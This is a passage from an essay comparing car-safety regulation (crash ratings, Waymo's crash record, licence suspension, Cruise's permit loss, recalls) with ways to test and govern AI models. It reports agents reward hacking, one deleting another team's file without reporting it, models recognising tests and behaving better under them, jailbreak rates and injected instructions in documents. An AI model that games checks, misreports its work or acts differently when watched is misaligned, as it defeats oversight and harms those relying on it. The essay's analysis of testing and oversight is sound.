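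The models in the experiment were small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and well behind the best of 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Current models do still fail when people deliberately try to get round their safeguards. The security company Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported rates in November 2026 of 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried fifty times against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This makes a safety score harder to interpret than a crash rating, because an attacker, unlike a concrete barrier, can search for weak spots.

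Stanovsky and colleagues propose sorting applications by risk instead of using benchmark scores to decide what is safe. High-stakes applications, such as medical diagnosis or driving, would need a person to oversee the system and auditors to examine its real output. Lower-stakes applications would need only warnings and labels. The proposal places much of the burden on the overseer, and the team asks for research into how to keep that person from approving output without checking it.

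Their argument against treating a benchmark score as a guarantee is convincing. But a test can be useful without guaranteeing anything, and much of what crash tests have achieved did not depend on a guarantee.

### Ranking models and finding faults

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crashes cars, publishes ratings that ordinary buyers understand, and makes the tests harder when manufacturers have learned to pass them. It cannot approve or ban a car, but Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, credits it with influencing what carmakers design and what people buy, and with supplying evidence for later federal rules. He proposes a similar body for AI. It would keep developing new tests of what models can do and what harm they cause, and give the results to the public and to regulators, who otherwise depend on what developers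 choose to tell them.

Frazier identifies some conditions that would be hard to reproduce for AI. Insurers have funded the Institute steadily since 1959, which left it free to contradict carmakers. When carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer than earlier ones, it tested the claim and found that the new cars cost more to repair. An AI consortium might have to take its money from developers through an independent trust, and would compete with them for staff. Frazier also accepts that car crashes are immediate, visible and familiar, whereas some harms from AI may take years to develop and puzzle even specialists.

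Crash ratings also have an advantage that he does not discuss. A rating is more likely to influence the market when the fault would hurt the customer, and people who buy a car with a good rating are mostly protecting themselves and their passengers. A model's safeguards against helping with weapons protect strangers, and a customer who wants such help would use the ratings to find the model with the weakest safeguards.

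Cheating is a fault of that kind. In December 2026 Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies whatever measures its success without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and ran each variant five times. Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

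| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Rewording the tasks might move these figures by several points, but it would probably not bring 62.8 percent down to 0.8 percent. A company choosing an agent for its customer records can learn something from the ranking, even though no theory connects the 25 scenarios to its own records. It should not expect the same rates, however, because Gray Swan wrote scenarios in which there was some way to cheat, and the company's own work may offer far fewer opportunities, or more tempting ones.

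People also want to infer large misdeeds from small ones. Cawley (2026) draws this inference in the headline of a report on the Gray Swan results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Crash tests support inferences in the opposite direction, from severe crashes to milder ones. Still, there is some evidence for Cawley's inference. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This supports treating a high cheating rate as a warning, but a low rate is weaker evidence that a model will behave well when the stakes are high, because tests of AI models have no equivalent of the physics that lets engineers infer safety at lower speeds from a crash test at a higher one.

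### How many clean trials are enough

A regulator that has no theory of how a system works can still estimate how often it fails by observing it many times. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is approximately *e*^(−*np*) for small *p*. This chance drops to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the regulator can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If a model had refused all 160 of the harmful requests, the regulator could have concluded only that it probably fails in less than 1.9 percent of such cases.

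By the same rule, a driving test proves little by itself. If a candidate drives for twenty minutes without a serious mistake, the examiner can conclude only that the candidate makes fewer than nine an hour. People's confidence in licensed drivers therefore has to come from what they already know about human beings.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

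Showing that automated cars are safer than human drivers takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate from RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, a difference barely large enough to rule out luck. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through driving alone before selling them. They wanted other methods of testing, and regulations that could change as evidence arrived.

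Measuring more common failures takes far fewer miles. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from the RAND graph that a million miles, which a hundred cars could cover in a year, would be enough to compare rates of crashes of all kinds. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and as often, so a million miles on a sunny test track would prove very little.

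Showing that an AI agent fails in fewer than one in a million tasks takes about three million trials without a failure. A company's bookkeeping agent that makes 10,000 payments a day could reach that number in 300 days, but somebody would have to check every payment, because any unnoticed failure would count as a success. Car crashes are hard to overlook, while a payment to the wrong supplier may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains. Three million routine payments also provide little evidence of how the agent would handle an unusual case, such as an invoice that a fraudster has designed to mislead it.

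The rule partly answers Stanovsky and colleagues. Pollsters can estimate how a country will vote without a theory of how voters think, provided they choose people at random. Likewise, trials taken at random from an agent's real work can support a conclusion about its failure rate even if nobody understands the model. But random sampling can't cover work that differs from the work in the sample, and people often find new uses for AI models as soon as they have them.

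### Waymo's record

Robotaxis provide the best example of evidence from real use. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, mostly in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. It compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. It also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city and for injury crashes that people do not report.

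In July 2026 researchers at or working with the IIHS published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report even very minor bumps involving automated cars, so the researchers read the description of each incident and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes.

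| Comparison | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
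| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The two comparisons agree closely on injuries, although their human benchmarks are very different. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. The rest is presumably mostly because Waymo focuses on the dense streets where its cars mostly drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The difference in benchmarks affects the final percentage less than one might expect, because each comparison also counts Waymo's crashes by its own standard. Even with the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76 percent fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than human drivers.

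Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so beating them is easier than matching an alert driver. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human one, though this rests on two crashes. The researchers also had to make a subjective judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report, and they erred on the side of counting too many of Waymo's. None of this seems likely to cancel a difference of two thirds. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, fairly describes Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

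Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show much about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas would have had only about one over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had none about a third of the time. Waymo has since driven close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo still considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately. Its combined figure for serious injuries and deaths implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be closer to 85 percent than 95, which would still be large.

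Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes two people who compare robotaxis with a new drug and reach opposite conclusions. A neurosurgeon notes that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. The other, who has written a book critical of the industry, objects that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been stopped long ago. The objection gets drug trials slightly wrong, since investigators mainly ask whether patients on the drug do worse than those without it. But pedestrians, unlike trial patients, have not agreed to take part. The neurosurgeon's argument applies only to companies with evidence like Waymo's. Other companies publish few or no figures for miles driven, and no national rule requires them to report mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

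Waymo's record also counts against part of the proposal in *Beyond Benchmarks*, which lists driving as an application where a person must always oversee the AI. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff, but nobody sits ready to brake, and the cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have. A system can evidently be safer than people before anyone fully understands its behaviour. However, the evidence came from real performance, as Stanovsky and colleagues recommend, and a benchmark score could not have replaced it.

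### What survives an update

Many versions of Waymo's software drove those 271 million miles. Strictly speaking, each new version needs its own safety record because, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, further training changes a model's weights and makes earlier proofs or validations of it obsolete. A fleet covering five million miles a week would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles, and few developers go that long without updating their software.

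Waymo combines the crashes of all versions in its main comparison because dividing them would leave too few to analyse. It notes that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers also combine several manufacturers' products when they study features such as automatic braking. Combining versions is a reasonable way to measure whether Waymo has made the roads safer. But it cannot show that the next version will be safe, and a fault introduced by the latest update could easily go unnoticed in the average.

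The older evidence is still useful for judging the company. Studies of the same programme published in 2017 and 2024 found crash rates 64 and 55 percent below those of human drivers, compared with the 68 percent that Teoh and colleagues found. The methods differed, so the similarity may be partly luck, but a developer that has kept its crash rate low through many updates probably has a decent process for catching bad updates. That is a reason to trust the process, but only while the company keeps following it.

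Tests also stay useful if a developer can repeat them easily. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo can rerun these simulations with each new version of the software. But Ullrich and colleagues warn that simulators differ from real roads, so a developer still has to check the results in real traffic.

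An AI developer could similarly keep a collection of past failures, such as the ambiguous instruction that led an agent to delete a company's records, and test every new version on them. It could also run the old and new versions on the same recent work and examine only the cases where they differ. This comparison needs far fewer than three million trials, but it can reveal only changes that show up in that work. The size of an update is a poor guide to its effects, because a little extra training can alter behaviour that nobody intended to change.

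### When the system recognises the test

All of these methods assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. Laboratories ran the test on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds, so the software could detect it from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. It then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

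Researchers have found that AI models, too, can often tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model may learn the difference without anyone intending it, perhaps because test tasks tend to look tidier or more contrived than real ones. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will behave worse outside it, but it weakens the evidence from a good result, and larger samples can't fix that. A tester can average out random effects of wording by trying many wordings, but if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, even three million clean trials may show only how it behaves when tested.

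A model can also pass a test by breaking its rules. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes checking for this by having another AI model read the complete record of what the tested model wrote and did. This is similar to a driving examiner watching how the candidate drives as well as checking whether they reach the destination. None of the tested models was told to cheat. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the checking model may miss some cases.

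European regulators responded to the Volkswagen affair by adding emissions tests on real roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to mix unannounced checks into an agent's ordinary tasks and compare its behaviour in them with its behaviour in formal tests. Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that they do not end up in training data, which also makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. But some of the most important tests are hard to disguise. An examiner cannot risk a company's only copy of its records to find out whether an agent will delete them, and a capable model may detect that substitute records are fake.

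## Suspension and revocation: removing dangerous drivers, fleets and models

Because no test catches every danger in advance, road authorities can also take a licence away. Removal keeps a dangerous driver off the road while it lasts, and the threat of it deters other drivers. It also gives the driver a reason to reform, for instance by dealing with a drinking problem, before asking for the licence back. A removal may serve only one of these purposes. A short suspension that begins a year after the offence protects hardly anyone, but it may still deter. Taking the licence of someone whose eyesight has failed protects people, although there is nothing to deter or reform.

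### How drivers lose their licences, and what it achieves

Most US states and many other countries use penalty points. Each offence adds points to a driver's record, and the points lapse after a time. In California, a speeding ticket adds one point and drunk driving adds two. The state can suspend a driver who collects four points within a year, six within two years or eight within three. After a serious offence such as drunk driving, authorities usually suspend the licence without waiting for points to add up. Many US states also suspend licences for reasons that have little to do with driving, such as unpaid fines or child support.

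To end a suspension, a driver typically waits out the period, pays a fee and shows proof of insurance. After a revocation, the driver may also have to pass the tests again. A suspension therefore often ends because time has passed, whether or not the person drives any better.

*Problem Driver Remediation* (Masten and Peck, 2004) pooled 35 studies that compared drivers subject to some official measure with drivers who were not. Suspension and revocation worked best, reducing crashes by 17 percent and violations by 21 percent. Warning letters and group meetings had smaller effects, and mailing educational material to drivers had no measurable effect. Losing a license seems to influence drivers more than education does, which fits the poor results of driver education for beginners.

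Still, 17 percent is a small effect for a measure that would prevent all crashes by suspended drivers if everyone obeyed it. The effect is small partly because studies also count crashes after the suspension ends, and partly because many people keep driving while suspended. McCartt, Geary and Berning (2003) had observers secretly follow people whose licences were suspended for drunk driving. In Milwaukee, 88 percent of those they observed drove anyway. In Bergen County, New Jersey, where the penalties for driving while suspended were heavier, 36 percent did.

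Suspended and revoked drivers who keep driving are dangerous as a group. DeYoung, Peck and Helander (1997) studied fatal two-car crashes in California, using the drivers who were not at fault as a rough sample of who was on the road. They found that suspended and revoked drivers were 3.7 times as likely to cause a fatal crash as drivers with valid licences. States suspend people who already drive badly, so this doesn't mean suspension made them worse, but it does mean that taking away a licence is a weak way to keep people off the road while they still have a car. After California began impounding the cars of people caught driving while suspended, first offenders had about 25 percent fewer crashes in the following year than similar drivers caught before the law took effect, and repeat offenders had about 38 percent fewer (DeYoung, 1999).

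Points systems mainly aim to deter people who still have their licences. *Driving Licenses Based on Points Systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012) combined studies from around the world and found that crashes, injuries and deaths fell by 15 to 20 percent when a country introduced points, but that the effect wore off in under eighteen months. New systems often arrive with publicity and extra policing, which may explain part of the initial fall. The effect may also fade because drivers overestimate their chance of getting caught at first and then learn that it is lower.

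### Do a few bad drivers cause most crashes?

Removing drivers would be very effective if a small, identifiable group caused most crashes. The economist John Quiggin assumes something like this in *Bad drivers should have their cars driven by robots (now with link)*. He starts from the rule of thumb that 20 percent of drivers cause 80 percent of crashes, applies it again to the remaining drivers, and concludes that 36 percent cause 96 percent. He offers no crash data for either figure.

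Crash records can seem to confirm Quiggin's rule even when it is wrong, because crashes are rare and some people are unlucky. In 1938 the US Bureau of Public Roads published the number of crashes that each of 29,531 Connecticut drivers had over six years. About 19 percent of the drivers had all the crashes, which is more extreme than the rule, and the 3.9 percent with two or more crashes had 36 percent of the total. If every driver had been equally safe, about 2.5 percent would still have had two or more crashes, and they would have had 21 percent of the total.

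A simple model shows how well a state can predict a driver's future crashes from past ones. It assumes that each driver's crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The rate varies between drivers according to a gamma distribution with shape 1, so the higher the rate, the fewer drivers have it. If the average, *m*, is 0.15 crashes per driver in three years, the share of drivers who have *n* crashes in that time is *m*^*n*/(1 + *m*)^(*n*+1), and a driver who has had *n* crashes can expect (*n* + 1)*m*/(1 + *m*) in the next three years.

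| Crashes in the first three years | Share of drivers | Expected crashes per driver in the next three years | Share of all crashes in the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 0.13 | 75.6% |
| One | 11.3% | 0.26 | 19.7% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 0.41 | 4.7% |

Drivers with two or more crashes are about three times as risky as drivers with none. But removing all of them would prevent less than 5 percent of crashes in the next period, and about two thirds of the drivers removed would not have crashed. Removing everyone with at least one crash would prevent 24 percent of crashes, but it would take 13 percent of drivers off the road, or 2.6 million people in a state with 20 million drivers.

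The model fits the Connecticut records well. From the state's average of 0.24 crashes per driver in six years, it predicts that 891 drivers would have exactly two crashes and 41 would have four or more. The actual numbers were 936 and 51, so drivers differ slightly more than the model assumes. If a state knew every driver's true risk, removing the worst 1.7 percent would prevent 8.6 percent of crashes. Selecting drivers by their crash records achieves about half of that. In the model, the fifth of drivers with the highest true risk account for only 52 percent of crashes, well below Quiggin's 80 percent.

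Quiggin also points out that traffic citations predict later crashes better than other information about a driver. Citations are a good basis for penalty points because they are more common than crashes and so give a state more evidence about each driver. But most of the drivers a state suspended would still not have crashed if they had kept driving. And if suspension reduces a driver's crashes by only 17 percent, suspending everyone with two or more crashes would reduce total crashes by less than 1 percent. Most of the value of suspension must therefore come from deterring other drivers, or from suspending the few who are much worse than the rest.

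Quiggin's proposal to make bad drivers ride in self-driving cars would at least let them get to work, which is one of the main reasons people drive while suspended. A commenter on his article objects that such cars cannot go everywhere, so the rule would still restrict where some people could live or travel. Still, the idea applies beyond driving, because a removal is easier to enforce and justify when the people affected have a safe substitute.

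### What there is to remove in AI

A driver is one person who keeps the same habits from car to car, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous AI system has to decide what to remove.

| What someone removes | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A user's account | That user's access through one deployer | The user's access elsewhere, and everyone else's access |
| One running copy | The task it was doing | Every other copy of the version |
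| A version | All copies that the developer controls | Downloaded copies, and later versions with the same fault |
| A use | One kind of task, for all users | The same model in other tasks |
| A company | Everything the company offers | Weights it has published, and technology it has sold |

The calculation about bad drivers works only because drivers differ, so a crash is some evidence that the driver is worse than others. If a thousand copies of an AI model all do the same work and ten of them make a serious mistake, those ten are no worse than the other 990. A company that replaces the ten with new copies should expect the same number of mistakes next month. But the mistakes are good evidence about the model version, because the company can pool the records of all thousand copies, which give it as much evidence as one driver would produce in decades.

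When one copy of a model fails, the default should be to suspect the whole version. But a copy may fail because of something it has read, such as a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and in that case stopping the copy prevents further harm. Stopping the copy is also the fastest response while people investigate.

Users differ from one another much as drivers do, and probably more, because a few of them intend harm. Closing an account after repeated attempted fraud therefore makes sense in the same way as suspending a reckless driver. Deterrence also works on users and companies. Withdrawing an AI model doesn't deter its successor, but it does give the developer a reason to train the next model more carefully. Reform also depends on the developer, which replaces the model with a changed version.

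Removing a version of a model can badly disrupt the work of people who did nothing wrong. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June 2026, every customer lost them, although the government's demand concerned only foreign users. Suspending a model may interrupt work at thousands of companies on the same afternoon, far more disruption than when a suspended driver loses a job. Regulators who know this will hesitate to act, and developers who expect them to hesitate have less to fear. It is often better to block only the dangerous use. If an agent deletes customer records when an instruction is ambiguous, its supplier can stop it from deleting records and still let it answer questions about them.

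### Cruise loses its permits

California has already had to decide how much of a company's driving to stop. In August 2023 one state agency allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, to offer paid rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, had no formal power at the time except to suspend or revoke them. The DMV thought either step too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

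Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected number of incidents, but each remaining car is as dangerous as before. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet. No human driver who knew what had happened would have done this, and nothing suggests that this car was different from the others.

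The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, for reasons that included the company's honesty as well as its cars' driving. The State Assembly's account describes claims that Cruise misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in other states too, and it never regained its Californian permits. General Motors ended its funding in late 2024, and in February 2025 the company confirmed that the passenger service would not return.

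The suspension protected the public completely, since a company cannot secretly run a fleet of marked cars through San Francisco the way a suspended driver can borrow a friend's car. It probably also taught other companies to show regulators the whole video. Penalties for concealment matter especially when regulators depend on a company's own recordings, as regulators of AI models also would. The suspension did less to reform Cruise, which closed before showing that its cars were safe enough to return. Cruise's owner, General Motors, still uses the technology in its driver-assistance system, which a person supervises.

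The DMV had acted against only one other company before June 2026. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly, small rounding errors had caused the software to register the car as being in the wrong place and shut itself off. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The company corrected the code, and the DMV later let it resume testing, but with a safety driver.

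California's DMV can now limit a fleet's size and location under the April 2026 rules, and it can also shorten the fleet's operating hours or require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by sending data on how it has dealt with the problem. A regulator whose only penalty is severe may wait too long to use it, as the DMV arguably did in August 2023, so the smaller penalties may make removal more frequent.

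### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered a planned construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, says a company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made its cars better at recognising closures.

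That did not solve the problem. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding another hazard, or both. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger whose car that week had "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" before the police chased it. Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

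Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports Waymo's statement that its cars drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the thirteen events in Phoenix and the Bay Area between 11 April and 18 May would be about one in every 30,000 passes. But most of those zones were presumably on ordinary streets, where the cars drive more slowly. The relevant failure rate is the one on freeways, which must have been higher, and nobody outside Waymo can calculate it from this figure.

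In June Waymo decided on a recall. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists 3,871 affected cars, all with the company's fifth-generation driving system. Waymo owned every car, so it had no customers to notify. Between 16 and 29 June it installed software that recognised freeway construction better, gave it priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that public rides resumed first in Phoenix.

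The same kind of failure happened again in the autumn. Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The DMV described two events. It said that three cars had entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic. It went onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. It is unclear whether the three incidents of 9 November were a separate event or the Burlingame one under another date.

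On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar it from every freeway in the state, and announced the change six days later. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the order covers testing as well as passenger service. Waymo told Paoletto that it would keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, so the ban on testing apparently applies only to driverless cars. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

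Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated" and pointed out that nobody was hurt at Burlingame. Its low rate of injury crashes is little evidence that its cars will notice a row of cones at 65 miles an hour, because the figure leaves out freeways. The people most at risk were construction workers on foot, who don't benefit from faster taxi rides. Two rounds of internal restrictions and a recall had failed to stop the entries, so the DMV was right to act before a collision. The DMV also stopped only the part of the service that had gone wrong, which it could not have ordered in 2023.

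On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one after a collision at a junction. In the collision, a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished the update for officers' signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes. Rivers reports that the November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The June recall covered 3,871.

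Before Waymo can return, the DMV wants proof that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. Requiring proof suits software better than the fixed suspensions that states use for people, because a driver may calm down in six months, but a version of a program does not improve with time.

Deciding what counts as proof is the hard part. To show that its cars enter fewer than one in 30,000 construction zones, Waymo would need about 90,000 passes without a failure. It could collect those on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, or faster in a simulator, but the June update had presumably passed the company's tests too. The department might do better to let the cars back in stages, starting at night on a few routes with no planned works. If it checked each closure the cars met, it would see a repeat of the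 fault while few people were exposed.

### Traffic tickets for a company

Until this summer, a police officer in California who saw a driverless car commit a moving violation had nobody to ticket. Officers in San Bruno discovered this in 2025 when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the department had written a new rule to close this gap.

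Since 1 July 2026 officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. They leave it in the car with the registration papers, or give it to the company's representative at the scene. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to forward each notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car might injure someone and marked the notice for priority review. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit or have it restricted.

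The notice must state the place, time and alleged violation and confirm that the software was driving. The DMV can then ask for video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. A notice to Waymo can therefore lead to a detailed account of what the car did, which the company can use to correct all its cars. With a human driver, a ticket is usually the officer's word against the driver's, and few drivers supply a recording.

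The notices resemble penalty points, but the DMV would have to divide them by miles driven instead of simply counting them. A fleet that drives five million miles a week covers about as many miles as 20,000 average American drivers. Even if it drove very well by human standards, it would collect more than four points in its first day or so, while a company with ten cars could drive terribly for months before reaching the same total. The DMV can adjust for mileage because its new rules also require companies to report it. It would also have to allow for the possibility that police watch driverless cars more closely than others.

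A similar system for AI agents would need someone to report violations, as the traffic officer does. A bank that sees an agent attempt a forbidden transfer could send a notice to the agent's supplier and a copy to a regulator. Sending the copy directly would be safer than California's approach, which relies on the car company to forward the notice. The regulator would also need to know how many transfers each supplier's agents attempt, or it would punish the most popular supplier.

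### A banned user and a retired model

A user whose account is closed for repeatedly trying to write password-stealing software can open another under a false name or go to a competitor. American states faced the same problem when suspended drivers applied for licences in other states, and they use the National Driver Register to check applicants. Deployers could share a similar list of banned users, though it would need strict limits. An innocent person on the list might lose access to every major AI service at once, and would need some way to see the evidence and appeal.

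Even a perfect list would not stop the user from running an open-weight model at home. The ban may still be worthwhile, because the user has to find and set up another model, which may be less capable, and someone with only a passing interest in stealing passwords may give up. But it will do least against skilled and determined people, who are also the ones most worth stopping. The results of impounding cars suggest that authorities should restrict something else the offender needs, in this case access to the online services where the stolen passwords work.

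A developer may withdraw a model that deletes records when an instruction is ambiguous, then release a successor under a new name a month later. If it trained both on similar data with similar methods, the successor may well have the same tendency. Waymo's recalls offer a mild example. The June recall covered the fifth generation of its driving system, since only those cars could drive on freeways without a driver, while Rivers reports that the November recalls covered both the fifth and sixth generations.

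Revocation follows the human driver, so someone who has lost a licence cannot get a clean one by changing their name. For an AI model, a regulator could attach the revocation to the fault. Before any later version received the same permissions, the developer would have to show that it passes the tests the old one failed. The regulator would add new tests of the same kind so that the developer could not simply train the model on the answers. The developer might reasonably object if the new model had nothing in common with the old one, but such a model should pass the tests easily.

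## Recall: correcting a fault in every copy

Under road law, a recall targets a fault rather than a driver. The manufacturer must correct the fault in every vehicle that has it, including the many in which it has never caused trouble. AI developers have a similar problem when thousands of copies of a model share one fault.

### From a complaint to a repair

In US law, a safety defect is a fault in a vehicle's design, construction, materials or performance that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. The law does not specify how much risk is unreasonable. According to *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* (Raviv, 2025), NHTSA considers what kind of component failed, how important it is to safe driving, how often it failed and in what circumstances. For example, a steering column that breaks in a few dozen cars is probably a safety defect,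 but a radio that stops working in every car is not.

The process usually starts with owners' complaints, news stories, or the figures on deaths, injuries and warranty claims that manufacturers must send to NHTSA. If something looks wrong, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the manufacturer questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, shows how much the agency can demand. It asked for every complaint, lawsuit and traffic citation, video of each incident, a list of all relevant software changes since March 2020, and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. An incomplete answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

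Most investigations that find a defect end when the manufacturer decides to recall the vehicles. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall but may have to defend the order in court. A manufacturer that knows of a safety defect is legally required to act on it, although companies often call their recalls voluntary and many recalls do begin with a company's own tests.

The manufacturer then files a public report on the defect and the remedy, writes to the registered owners by first-class mail, and corrects the vehicles free of charge. It must also report its progress on a schedule that Ansley, who heads NHTSA's recall management division, sets out in a letter to Waymo about a 2026 recall as eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. If the agency doubts the remedy, it can open a recall query, an investigation of the recall itself.

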